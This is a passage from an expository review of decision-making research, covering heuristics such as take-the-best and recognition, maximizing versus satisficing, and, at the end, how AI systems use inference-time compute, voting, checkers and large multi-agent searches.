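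On average, students chose the option with the higher expected value 72 per cent of the time. This share had a correlation of 0.27 with cognitive reflection scores and 0.28 with numeracy scores. Students with high working memory scores also chose the higher-value option more often than those with low scores.

Only about 5 per cent of the students consistently reported calculating or estimating expected values (each prize multiplied by its probability), and these reports were unrelated to any of the ability scores. Calculation wasn't always reliable, either. One student, trying to work out 5 per cent of $1,600, which is $80, hesitated between $30 and $300.

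Instead, the students with higher scores reported a larger number of simple considerations. They might note that a chance was small, that one prize was much larger than the other, or that a 20 per cent chance of losing money is an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing. Offered a choice between a sure $50 and a small chance of $4,000, one student with low scores took the $50 because the chance of winning was very low. A student with high scores also noticed the low chance, but took the gamble because $50 was so little compared with $4,000.

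The quarter of students whose choices best matched expected values reported 1.78 considerations per choice, compared with 0.94 for the bottom quarter. Students who reported more considerations also took longer to choose. Once Cokely and Kelley accounted for the number of considerations, test scores no longer helped predict who chose well.

These reports are imperfect evidence of what the students were thinking. The students gave them after choosing, so some may have invented reasons to justify their choices, and articulate students may have described the same thoughts in more detail than others did. The choices also involved imaginary money. The results don't show that making people list more considerations would improve their choices.

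In this experiment, people of higher cognitive ability searched more, meaning they examined more information before deciding. Gobet's chess masters considered fewer first moves than weaker players, but they had to think of the moves themselves, while the experimenters here supplied both options. Cokely and Kelley warn against concluding that people of higher ability always search more, since other researchers have found that they rely on simpler methods when these work well.

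### When ability helps and when it doesn't

Higher cognitive ability reduces some reasoning errors much more than others. In 1998 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that people with higher ability were less prone to several well-known biases. One was the *framing effect*, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts, such as "the treatment will save 200 of 600 patients" and "with the treatment, 400 of 600 patients will die."

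Ten years later, Stanovich and West found that many of these biases, including framing effects, had little or no relationship with ability when each person saw only one version of a problem. This can be reconciled with their earlier result because people who see both versions can notice that they should give the same answer. More able people may be better at applying a rule of consistency once they see that it is relevant, but no better at noticing its relevance when the problem gives no hint. However, Cokely and Kelley describe other research in which numerate people were less affected by some kinds of framing because they readily converted "74% correct" into "26% incorrect".

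People of higher ability tend to do better at a task that requires repeated guesses. Suppose a light flashes red 70 per cent of the time and green 30 per cent, in random order, and a person has to predict each flash. Always guessing red is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70 per cent of trials and green on the rest, which psychologists call *probability matching*. Their success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. In experiments published in 2003, West and Stanovich found that students who always chose the more likely outcome had higher ability on average than those who matched. Always guessing red also takes less effort, because it doesn't require a new decision on each trial.

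Even on problems with a tempting wrong answer, people of higher cognitive ability may not need to think longer. Wim De Neys and colleagues have asked people to answer such problems twice. The first time, they must answer almost immediately while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves little capacity for reasoning. They can then take as long as they like to reconsider. People whose final answer is right often gave that answer the first time. Higher ability is also more closely related to getting the first answer right than to correcting a wrong one.

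This is a problem for the usual interpretation of the cognitive reflection test, which is that high scorers do well because they stop and check their first idea. Some of them apparently have a better first idea, as strong chess players often do. They may have practised similar arithmetic so often that the right answer comes automatically.

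## When do simple rules that ignore information do better?

Simple rules that ignore information can match and sometimes beat more thorough methods when people have little experience to learn from, or when the extra information mostly repeats what they already know. More able people don't seem to use such rules more often overall, but they are somewhat better at using them where they work. In the previous section, the students who chose best considered more sides of each gamble, but they were given the exact prizes and probabilities. In many other decisions, people have to learn from experience how useful each clue is.

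### Take-the-best

Suppose someone doesn't know whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants but has to choose one. They can use *cues*, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, such as having a football team in the top division. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a rule for such questions called *take-the-best*.

The rule requires a ranking of cues by *validity*, or how often each one points to the right answer when it separates two cities. If one large German city has a top football team and another doesn't, the city with the team is larger 87 per cent of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. The steps are:

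1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, compare them on the most valid cue.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and don't know that the other has it too, choose the first city and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next cue.
4. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

The first four cues don't distinguish Hamburg from Cologne. Neither is the national capital, both have hosted an exposition, both had a top football team at the time, and both are on the Intercity rail line. The fifth cue is whether the city is a state capital. Only Hamburg is, so a person using the rule correctly picks Hamburg and stops there, without reaching the sixth cue, a one-letter code on car licence plates, which favours Cologne. Someone who counted favourable cues would find five for each city and have to guess.

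Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. They simulated people who had heard of anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew varying amounts about them. They compared the rule with other methods, including *multiple regression*, a standard statistical method that weights every cue, accounts for overlap between them, and adds up the results.

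| Method | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Counting favourable cues, weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Counting favourable cues | 65.6% |
| Like take-the-best, but with cues in random order | 64.7% |
| Weighted sum of favourable and unfavourable cues | 62.3% |

Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the methods that combine cues used all 20. The weighted sum came last because it sometimes favoured a city the person had never heard of over one they recognized. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made it always choose the recognized city, the gap disappeared.

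This tie is less impressive than it looks because the averages include many simulated people who had heard of few cities. For them, most of the methods largely came down to recognition and guessing. Even using the cues in random order lowered the average by only about one percentage point, though it lowered the score of people who knew everything by about four. The simulation also supplied the ranking of cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected that working out such a ranking takes a lot of computation, so the rule is simple to use but not to learn.

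### Why ignoring information can help

When people use past cases to predict new ones, their average squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average. *Variance* is how much the predictions would change if the person had happened to see different cases. *Noise* is the unpredictability of the thing itself, which no method can remove. (In the section on forecasting, "noise" meant random error in people's forecasts, which is closer to variance here.)

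Suppose a renter wants to predict the rent of the next flat advertised on a street. Rents there average €1,100, with a standard deviation of €200, and the renter knows the citywide average is €1,000. One method is to ignore the street and predict €1,000. This has a bias of €100 and no variance, so the expected squared error is 100² + 0 + 200², or 50,000. The other method is to average the rents of the flats the renter has already seen on the street. This has no bias, but its variance is 200² divided by the number of flats.

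| Flats seen on the street | Error when ignoring the street | Error when using the street's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 44,000 |

With two flats, the renter does better by ignoring what they suggest about the street. With four, the methods do equally well, and with more, ignoring the information is no longer better. The advantage also disappears if the street is unusual enough. For example, if rents there averaged €1,200, the methods would do equally well after a single flat.

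However, ignoring the street is never the best the renter could do. A renter who knew that streets typically differ from the city average by about €100 could, after seeing two flats, weight the street's average by one third and the city's by two thirds. This would reduce the error to about 46,700, lower than with either average alone. The simple rule is useful to someone who doesn't know enough to set those weights. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues defend rational norms against the claim that fast and frugal rules make them unnecessary. The renter's example supports their view, because we need the theory of prediction to explain why the simple rule works and when it will stop working.

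Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the distinction between bias and variance to explain how a rule like take-the-best can be more accurate than methods that use more information. Regression estimates a weight for every cue while accounting for all the others, and with few cases those weights partly reflect chance, a problem called *overfitting*. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, which changes less from sample to sample.

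This can't explain the tie in the 1996 contest, because the cue ranking and the regression weights came from the same cities that the questions were about. A 1999 study by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein provides better evidence. It covered 20 topics, including professors' salaries and how long different mammals sleep. On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best only to 71.

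Two properties of the cues also matter. If two cues overlap, the second mostly repeats the first, so ignoring it loses little. And if one cue outweighs all the rest combined, the rest can't reverse a choice based on it. Suppose the right way to compare two flats is to add up points for four features, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three total only 7, so a flat with the first feature always beats one without it. Each later feature also outweighs all those after it combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up the points. If the features were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, a flat with only the first would lose to one with only the second and third, but take-the-best would choose the flat with the first.

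### When recognizing fewer cities helps

The first step of take-the-best is also a rule on its own, called the *recognition heuristic*. If you recognize only one of two things, you infer that it ranks higher on whatever you are judging. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) showed that people who use this rule can do worse when they know more.

In one example, three sisters in Paris take a test on the 100 largest German cities. Each question asks which of two cities is larger. The youngest sister has heard of none of them, the middle one of 50, and the eldest of all 100. If a sister recognizes only one city in a pair, choosing it is right 80 per cent of the time. If she recognizes both, she relies on her other knowledge and is right 60 per cent of the time. If she recognizes neither, she guesses.

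There are 4,950 possible pairs. The middle sister recognizes exactly one city in 2,500 of them, both in 1,225 and neither in 1,225. She can expect 2,000 correct answers from the first group, 735 from the second and 612.5 from the third, or 67.6 per cent overall. The eldest can never use recognition, so she gets 60 per cent, and the youngest gets 50 per cent.

In general, for someone who recognizes *n* of *N* cities, the expected share of correct answers is

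[2*n*(*N* − *n*)*α* + (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)*β*] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *α* is the accuracy of recognition and *β* the accuracy of further knowledge. With the sisters' figures, the best number to recognize is 60, which gives 68.1 per cent. Someone who recognizes only 20 cities does as well as someone who recognizes all 100.

This *less-is-more effect* occurs whenever *α* is greater than *β*, provided that both stay the same however many cities a person recognizes. This assumption is strong, because people who have heard of more cities usually know more about them too. If the eldest sister's studies had raised her *β* to 0.7, she would have beaten the middle sister. Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran a simulation that learned the names of 83 German cities in order of how well known they were to American students, so that both *α* and *β* could vary. Even with two good cues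 about every city, the simulation got fewer answers right when it recognized all 83 cities than when it recognized 23. With nine cues, the effect almost vanished.

Recognition is informative here because newspapers write more about large cities. The number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning a German city correlated at 0.70 with its population and at 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. The rule is useless when fame is unrelated to what is being judged, such as which of two Swiss cities is closer to Interlaken.

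The evidence that real people do better by knowing less is thin. The best-known example is a single question put to about a dozen people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said that San Diego was larger than San Antonio, while all of the Germans got it right. (San Antonio was the larger city by the 2020 census.) In a larger test, 52 students in Chicago scored practically the same on German cities (71.4 per cent) as on American ones (71.1 per cent). It is surprising that they did no better on their own country, but this doesn't show that knowing less improved their answers.

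In a third experiment, 16 people in Munich saw the names of American cities over four weeks, so that unfamiliar names began to feel familiar. Their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent on questions where they had at first recognized only one of the two cities, which are the questions where new familiarity could do the most harm. The drop was only just significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04).

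Critics have mostly questioned whether people ignore everything else once they recognize one option. In one of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, 22 students chose the recognized city 90 per cent of the time. But they may also have known something about that city that suggested it was large.

To separate the two, the researchers taught another 21 students that German cities with top football teams tend to be larger, and that certain well-known cities had no team. The students still chose those cities over unrecognized ones in 273 of 296 cases. This doesn't show that they ignored what they had learned, because a student who weighed both recognition and the football information should have made the same choice. From the figures they were given, an unrecognized city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, and a city with a team was larger than one without 78 per cent of the time. The football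 information alone therefore gave the unrecognized city only a 56 per cent chance of being larger, whereas recognized cities were larger than unrecognized ones about 80 per cent of the time.

Later experiments found that people rarely ignore other information when they have it. Even in an experiment that Thorsten Pachur, Arndt Bröder and Julian Marewski designed to favour the rule, further knowledge affected the choices of half the participants. The dispute has continued. When Pohl, Vitouch and Marewski (2011) edited a special journal issue on the subject, they could not agree on parts of their own editorial and wrote separate sections.

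### Choosing a rule to suit the task

If simple rules work in some situations and fail in others, people need to choose which rule to use. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people choose by weighing a rule's accuracy against the effort it takes. They measured effort by counting the basic mental steps that a rule requires, such as reading a value or adding two numbers.

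By this count, comparing two flats on five weighted features takes ten readings, ten multiplications, eight additions and one comparison. Comparing them on only the most important feature takes two readings and one comparison. The shorter method makes more sense when time is limited or one feature matters far more than the rest, and Payne and colleagues found that people changed how they searched under these conditions.

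Bröder and colleagues tested whether people also favor the approach that earns more. Participants chose between imaginary shares and could pay to see facts about each company, such as whether its turnover had grown. The extra facts improved choices enough to cover their cost in only some versions of the experiment. Across 11 versions, the proportion of participants whose choices fitted take-the-best was higher when that rule earned more relative to weighing all the facts, with a correlation of 0.83. But in every version, a significant minority used the less profitable approach.

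People tend to collect a lot of information at first and have to learn that they can do without some of it. In a similar experiment by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks, 38 per cent of participants kept buying a piece of information that was objectively useless.

A single procedure could also explain these results, without people switching between separate rules. People may gather evidence until they have enough, and raise or lower the amount they require. Someone who requires very little will often behave like someone using take-the-best.

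### Who uses simple rules?

In Bröder's first experiment with the share-trading game, participants who used take-the-best were slightly more intelligent than those who weighed all the facts. If thorough rules are hard work, we would expect the more intelligent participants to favour them instead. He and his colleague then noticed that take-the-best happened to pay about 10 per cent more in that game. In two further experiments, published in 2003, Bröder again found that take-the-best users were slightly more intelligent where the rule paid better. This suggests that intelligence helped them discover which rule was more profitable.

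An experiment by Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer that directly changed people's spare capacity supports this explanation. Half the participants had to count the nines in a stream of digits while they traded. Take-the-best paid slightly better, but only 26 per cent of the distracted participants used it, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The hard part therefore seems to have been finding out that the simple rule was worth using.

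The result depends on showing participants the facts on a screen. When they had to recall the facts from memory, a distracting task made them use take-the-best more. Recalling each fact took effort, and stopping early saved some of it.

Research on ageing also suggests that people differ in how they choose between rules. In 2007, Rui Mata and colleagues compared 163 adults in two groups, with average ages of 24 and 71. For some participants all the cues were equally useful, and for others some cues were clearly more useful than others. Both age groups used simpler rules more when the cues differed in usefulness. But in both situations the older adults looked up less information and used simpler rules than the younger adults did, and differences in fluid intelligence helped to explain this. Lower ability therefore went with using simple rules even when the cues were equally useful and such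 rules were less suitable.

Older adults are also less likely to drop a simple rule when it leads to a bad answer. *Ecological rationality* (2012), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which Germans judged which of two diseases was more common. Almost everyone has heard of leprosy, but it is practically extinct in Germany, so an unfamiliar disease paired with it is usually the better choice. Older adults chose the recognized disease in pairs like this more often than younger adults did, and differences in fluid ability again explained part of the gap.

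Older adults don't always use simpler rules, however. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* (2024) estimated which rules people used to choose between gambles. The rules older adults used required an average of 15.4 mental operations, compared with 15.3 for younger adults. These figures come from a model fitted to people's choices, not from watching them search.

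Expertise may have a different effect from general ability. In 2009, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two homes was more likely to be burgled. Participants were given eight facts about each home, such as whether it had an alarm or post piling up in the letterbox. Take-the-best better predicted the choices of the burglars and police officers, while a rule that weighs and adds all the facts better predicted the students' choices.

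The experts presumably knew which fact mattered most, whereas the students lacked the experience to know what they could safely ignore. But the homes existed only as descriptions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the experts' answers were more accurate. A rule can also predict people's choices even if they didn't use it to make them.

On balance, people of higher cognitive ability seem to be better at choosing which rule to use, rather than preferring simple rules in general. The evidence from share trading and ageing supports this, although the differences in intelligence were small and most of the tasks had only a few options and cues. Experts may well use simple rules more within their own field, because they have already learned which cue to trust.

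That knowledge can go out of date. After 80 rounds of the trading game, Bröder and Schiffer changed which rule paid better, and most participants kept using the one they had learned, even when they got a hint that something had changed. A burglar who has always looked for an alarm first might keep doing so in a neighbourhood where every house has one.

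## Do people who try to examine every option get better results?

There is no good evidence that people get better results by trying to examine every option. In one study, graduates who described themselves as maximizers found better-paid jobs. In another, adults who described themselves this way reported more bad outcomes in their lives. Neither study counted how many options people examined, and both used a questionnaire that doesn't separate wanting the best option from comparing many options.

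### The maximization scale

Simon's theory was about how people in general choose. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, used it to measure how people differ. Their *maximization scale* has 13 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The average is their score. The statements include:

- "I never settle for second best."
- "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend."
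- "Renting videos is really difficult. I'm always struggling to pick the best one."

Another is about flicking through other television channels while trying to watch a programme.

Schwartz and colleagues gave the maximization scale to 1,747 people in seven samples of students and other adults. High scorers tended to regret their choices more, as measured by a separate scale (a correlation of 0.52). They also tended to be less happy (−0.25) and more depressed (0.34). The correlation with happiness shrank to −0.08 after adjusting for regret, so regret may partly explain it. But we can't tell from a survey whether maximizing makes people unhappy or unhappy people answer such questions differently.

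Schwartz and colleagues also asked 401 students in Vancouver to recall a recent purchase of about $5 or about $500. High scorers were less pleased with what they had bought (a correlation of −0.16). They remembered taking longer to decide (0.18) and considering slightly more products (0.12). Scores therefore accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how many products people remembered considering, which makes the scale a poor guide to how widely people search.

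### Graduates looking for jobs

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed 548 students at 11 colleges and universities who were starting to look for work in the autumn of their final year. The students answered 11 of the scale's items in November 2001 and reported their progress then, in February and in May. The table compares students who scored above average with those who scored below average.

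| | Higher scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications planned, top 15 universities (median) | 30 | 30 |
| Applications planned, other universities (median) | 20 | 10 |
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings about the search in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |

The higher scorers earned $7,430 (20 per cent) more but were a little less satisfied. They already felt worse in November, when they were beginning to look for jobs, so the jobs they found can't explain all of their unhappiness. The students also rated their satisfaction before they started work, so the ratings are predictions.

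The salary gap is less certain than it looks because the salary analysis included only about 120 of the 548 students, and higher scorers were also somewhat more likely to be men and to attend top universities. After adjusting for these differences and for age, subject and grades, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on the nine-point scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. The two halves of the sample probably differed by about 1.7 points, which implies an adjusted gap of roughly $4,400.

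### Did more searching raise their pay?

The table shows how many applications students said in November they expected to make, not how many they made. Even 30 applications would cover a tiny share of the jobs available, so neither group came close to an exhaustive search.

Iyengar and colleagues found no significant difference between higher and lower scorers in the number of interviews or job offers. If higher scorers earned more because they applied more widely, they should have had more of one or the other. Higher scorers did rely more on outside help, such as careers services, company and industry rankings, family advice, and comparisons with other students, and this accounted for part of the salary gap. Looking up the fastest-growing industries could help a student earn more by applying to better places rather than to more of them, which would be a benefit of selective search.

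Higher scorers may also have cared more about pay or bargained harder over it. To find out whether searching more raises pay, researchers would have to assign some students at random to look at more jobs.

A higher salary is also not necessarily a better result. Someone who earns $44,515 for a 60-hour week gets about $14 an hour, while someone who earns $37,085 for a 40-hour week gets about $18. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure working conditions, colleagues or prospects for promotion. If the better-paid jobs were worse in these ways, the higher scorers may have had good reason to be less satisfied.

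### Adults who reported worse outcomes

In *Maximizers versus satisficers*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007) studied 360 adults aged 18 to 88 in the Pittsburgh area, nearly half of them recruited through organizations that serve poorer residents. The participants completed the maximization scale and a six-part test of decision-making skill. One part checks whether people rate minced beef the same whether it is labelled "20% fat" or "80% lean". Another checks whether they can ignore money they have already spent and can't recover. A third checks how consistent their judgements about risk are.

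Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from ruining clothes in the wash to spending a night in jail. Rarer outcomes counted for more. For most outcomes, people got credit for avoiding them only if they could have experienced them. Someone without a driving licence, for example, got no credit for not losing one.

People who scored higher on the maximization scale tended to do worse on the skills test (correlation −0.19) and to report worse outcomes (−0.26). The link with outcomes was still significant, at −0.13, after Parker and colleagues adjusted for decision-making skill, education, age, social position and other decision-making habits.

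Parker and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed. People who have had bad experiences, or who know they decide badly, may try harder to find the best option. Higher scorers also tended to have less education and to come from poorer areas, where mistakes may be harder to fix.

The scale may not have identified thorough searchers. High scorers were more likely to say that they put off decisions (0.37) and that they decide on the spur of the moment (0.31), but no more likely to say that they are logical and systematic. Parker and colleagues suggest that people who postpone a decision may end up making it in a hurry. The items about struggling to choose a gift or a video may mainly identify people who find decisions difficult.

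These findings are compatible with the salary study, because a person can have a well-paid job and still make everyday mistakes, such as getting locked out of the house. Parker and colleagues suggest that people who try to maximize may concentrate on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that matter. Cheek and Schwartz describe a 2010 study by Polman in which maximizers had more good outcomes and more bad ones. For example, someone who applies for more jobs can expect more offers and more rejections, although the higher-scoring graduates in the salary study did not receive significantly more offers.

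### A goal and a strategy

By 2016 researchers had published 11 scales of maximizing, which often gave conflicting results. To resolve this, Cheek and Schwartz proposed counting people as maximizers only if they both aim to choose the best option and compare many options to find it. They argued that regret and difficulty in deciding may be causes or results of maximizing, and that a scale should not count them as part of it.

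A person can want the best option without examining every option. Someone who wants the best washing machine may buy the one a consumer magazine rates highest. Wanting the best is also different from having high standards. Suppose one house seller will accept any offer of at least $500,000, another wants the best offer available, and the highest offer each gets is $475,000. The second seller accepts and the first refuses, so the first has the higher standard despite satisficing.

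The goal seems to do little harm to how people feel. Cheek and Schwartz describe a 2008 analysis of more than 5,000 people's answers to the original scale, which divided the items into three groups:

- People who agreed with the items about high standards tended to enjoy thinking more. They were also more perfectionistic and felt more regret, but they were no less happy or satisfied with life.
- People who agreed with the items about comparing alternatives felt more regret and were less satisfied with life.
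- People who agreed with the items about difficult decisions felt more regret, were less satisfied with life and were more depressed.

In the same year, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse argued in *Are maximizers really unhappy?* that many items in the original scale do not measure whether people seek the best option. On their own scale, which mostly measures that goal, high scorers felt more regret than low scorers but were no less satisfied with life.

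The evidence against trying to examine every option is less consistent. When Turner and colleagues wrote new questionnaire items in 2012, people who found decisions difficult were less happy and optimistic, but people who compared more alternatives were no more or less happy or optimistic than others. Difficulty with deciding may therefore explain more of the unhappiness than searching does.

Hughes and Scholer (2017), in *When Wanting the Best Goes Right or Wrong*, looked at why some people who want the best end up frustrated. They compared two kinds of motivation, a focus on making gains and a tendency to evaluate and compare critically. Both were associated with wanting the best, but only the second was associated with searching through many alternatives. People who searched this way felt more frustrated during a decision task, perhaps partly because they returned to options they had already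 rejected. Hughes (2018), in *Adaptive and Maladaptive Maximizing*, found similar relationships when people considered important decisions in their own lives.

Going back over rejected options may also waste effort, as it would for the renter in the earlier example, unless the person has learned something new about them. But people who feel frustrated haven't necessarily chosen badly.

### Newer evidence

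Researchers still disagree about whether maximizing includes both the goal of getting the best option and the strategy of comparing alternatives. If it does, having both should affect outcomes beyond the separate effects of each. Sassaman (2018), in *Who are Maximizers, Really?*, tested this on 16 outcomes and found no support. Dowden (2019) concluded from two samples of students that comparing alternatives is one possible result of maximizing, not part of it. Both sources are conference posters, so they give limited detail.

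Research on maximizing has largely looked at how people feel. *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022) combined 683 estimates from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, to study what strengthens or weakens the link between maximizing and lower wellbeing. Financial wellbeing may be an exception to the generally negative pattern. *When "good enough" is not good enough* (Silber, Hoffmann and Belli, 2024) found that people who scored higher on maximizing had better financial wellbeing. This agrees with the salary result but has the same problem, since people with secure finances may also find it easier to hold out for the best.

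In *Unpacking maximizing in consumer choices*, Shamim (2025) reviewed research on shopping and called for more varied methods and more comparisons between cultures. One useful method would be to give people options of known quality and record how many they examine and how good their choice is, neither of which a questionnaire can measure.

### Are the goal and the strategy related to cognitive ability?

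These studies provide little evidence on whether people of higher cognitive ability are more likely to want the best option or to compare every option. Schwartz and colleagues found no significant difference in SAT scores between 26 students with high maximization scores and 28 with low ones. The two groups also solved about the same number of anagrams. With so few students, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

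Iyengar and colleagues found no significant relationship between maximizing and university grades, although people who scored high on maximizing were slightly more common at top universities (a correlation of 0.10). Parker and colleagues found that high scorers had weaker decision-making skills, but their test measures specific skills, such as ignoring past spending, rather than general ability. They told participants to expect some items from an intelligence test, but do not report how maximizing was related to the answers.

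All three studies used a single total score. If abler people were more likely to want the best but less likely to compare every option, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave the total unrelated to ability. The link between high standards and enjoying thinking doesn't show whether abler people have higher standards, because people can enjoy thinking without being especially good at it.

Ability could also affect how well examining every option works, since people who judge options accurately gain more from each additional one they examine. Cheek and Schwartz propose studying people's ability to find the best option, which may depend on their decision-making skill and working memory, the number of options, and the time available. They predict that people will be unhappiest if they want the best and compare many alternatives but can't tell which one is best.

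## Do more capable AI systems think longer, and does it help them?

AI systems usually give better answers when they do more computation before answering, but the gains shrink as the computation increases, and sometimes the answers get worse. Newer models tend to need less computation than older ones to reach the same result. However, developers also let their strongest models work much longer on problems that earlier models couldn't solve, so more capable systems don't always think less.

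### Ways to spend more computation

*Inference-time compute* is the computation a trained AI model uses to produce an answer. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Producing each token takes computation, so researchers often measure a model's effort by counting tokens.

A model can spend more tokens on a longer chain of reasoning, as o3 did in the medical experiments. Researchers can also lengthen the chain artificially. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *budget forcing*. When the model signals that it has finished thinking, researchers replace that signal with the word "Wait", and the model then usually reconsiders its work so far.

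Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, then take the most common answer or use a checker to choose one. In *tree search*, the model proposes several next steps, evaluates them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Developers can also run many *agents* at once. An agent is a copy of a model that can use tools such as a web browser, and agents can send one another their results.

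Asking a model the same question many times mainly broadens the search. A longer chain of reasoning may deepen it, but the model may also start over repeatedly within the chain. It is therefore not possible to tell from the number of tokens how broad or deep a search was, just as it is not possible to tell from the number of nodes in chess.

### What is lost without a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the model succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Without one, the result depends on how we choose among the answers.

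| How we choose among 20 attempts | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 88% |
| Most common answer, if every wrong answer is different | 62% |
| Checker that also accepts one wrong answer in ten | 52% |
| At random | 10% |
| Most common answer, if 30% of attempts give the same wrong answer | 7% |

Voting among several attempts works well if the wrong answers differ from one another, because two correct answers are then enough to win. But if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer, voting does worse than a single attempt, and more attempts make it worse still.

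With the imperfect checker, we take the first answer it accepts. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right and accepted, and a 9 per cent chance of being wrong and accepted. So an accepted answer has a 53 per cent chance (10/19) of being right, however many attempts the model makes.

The attempts also have to be independent. A success rate of 10 per cent across many problems might mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others. In that case, 20 attempts are no better than one, even with a perfect checker.

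### Training can replace search in board games

Board games suit this question because the rules determine who has won, and researchers can vary how much a program searches. In 2018, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth of the roughly 60 million examined by Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its neural network, which suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, made up for the smaller search.

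But AlphaZero still relied on search. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played Go, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with ten times as much training needed to examine only about a fifteenth as many nodes per move to play equally well.

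The better-trained program would play better still if it examined 1,500 nodes instead of 100. Whether developers should put more compute into training or search depends partly on how often people will use the program. Training uses compute once, but search uses it on every move, so extra training makes more sense for a program that will play millions of games.

For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 10 million games, then trained a neural network to predict those evaluations. The network scores each legal move without considering any replies and plays the one with the highest score. Its blitz rating against people on Lichess was 2895, which is grandmaster level, although it did much worse against other programs. In effect, most of the search took place before the game, when Stockfish produced the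 billions of evaluations the network learned from.

Although some neural networks play chess without search, the strongest chess programs now combine a learned evaluation of positions with a very large search. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a small neural network that evaluates positions better than its old hand-written rules and is still fast enough for the program to examine millions of positions per second.

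Some evidence suggests that training can also partly replace search in language models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that when a model reconsiders its answer during use, it usually keeps its first answer. But training a model on examples that include reconsideration makes its first answers more accurate.

A 2025 study found that training models to reason mainly raised their success rate on a single attempt. The original models caught up when they could make many attempts. This suggests that training made the models more likely to find good solutions on the first try, but didn't give them new ones. Other researchers disagree because they have found solutions that only the trained models could produce.

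### Ten thousand agents

A recent mathematical proof shows how large a search can now be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, but for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether they allow the speed of a smooth flow to grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, roughly equivalent to one agent working for a century. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars",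 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The search was large but selective. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove that they can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. Later, it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. People made several of these decisions, so this success doesn't show that the agents could have directed such a large search by themselves.

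The agents also had a very good checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, and the translation and checking took another 17 hours. In mathematics, developers can tolerate thousands of failed attempts because they can recognize one success, which is much harder to do with a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

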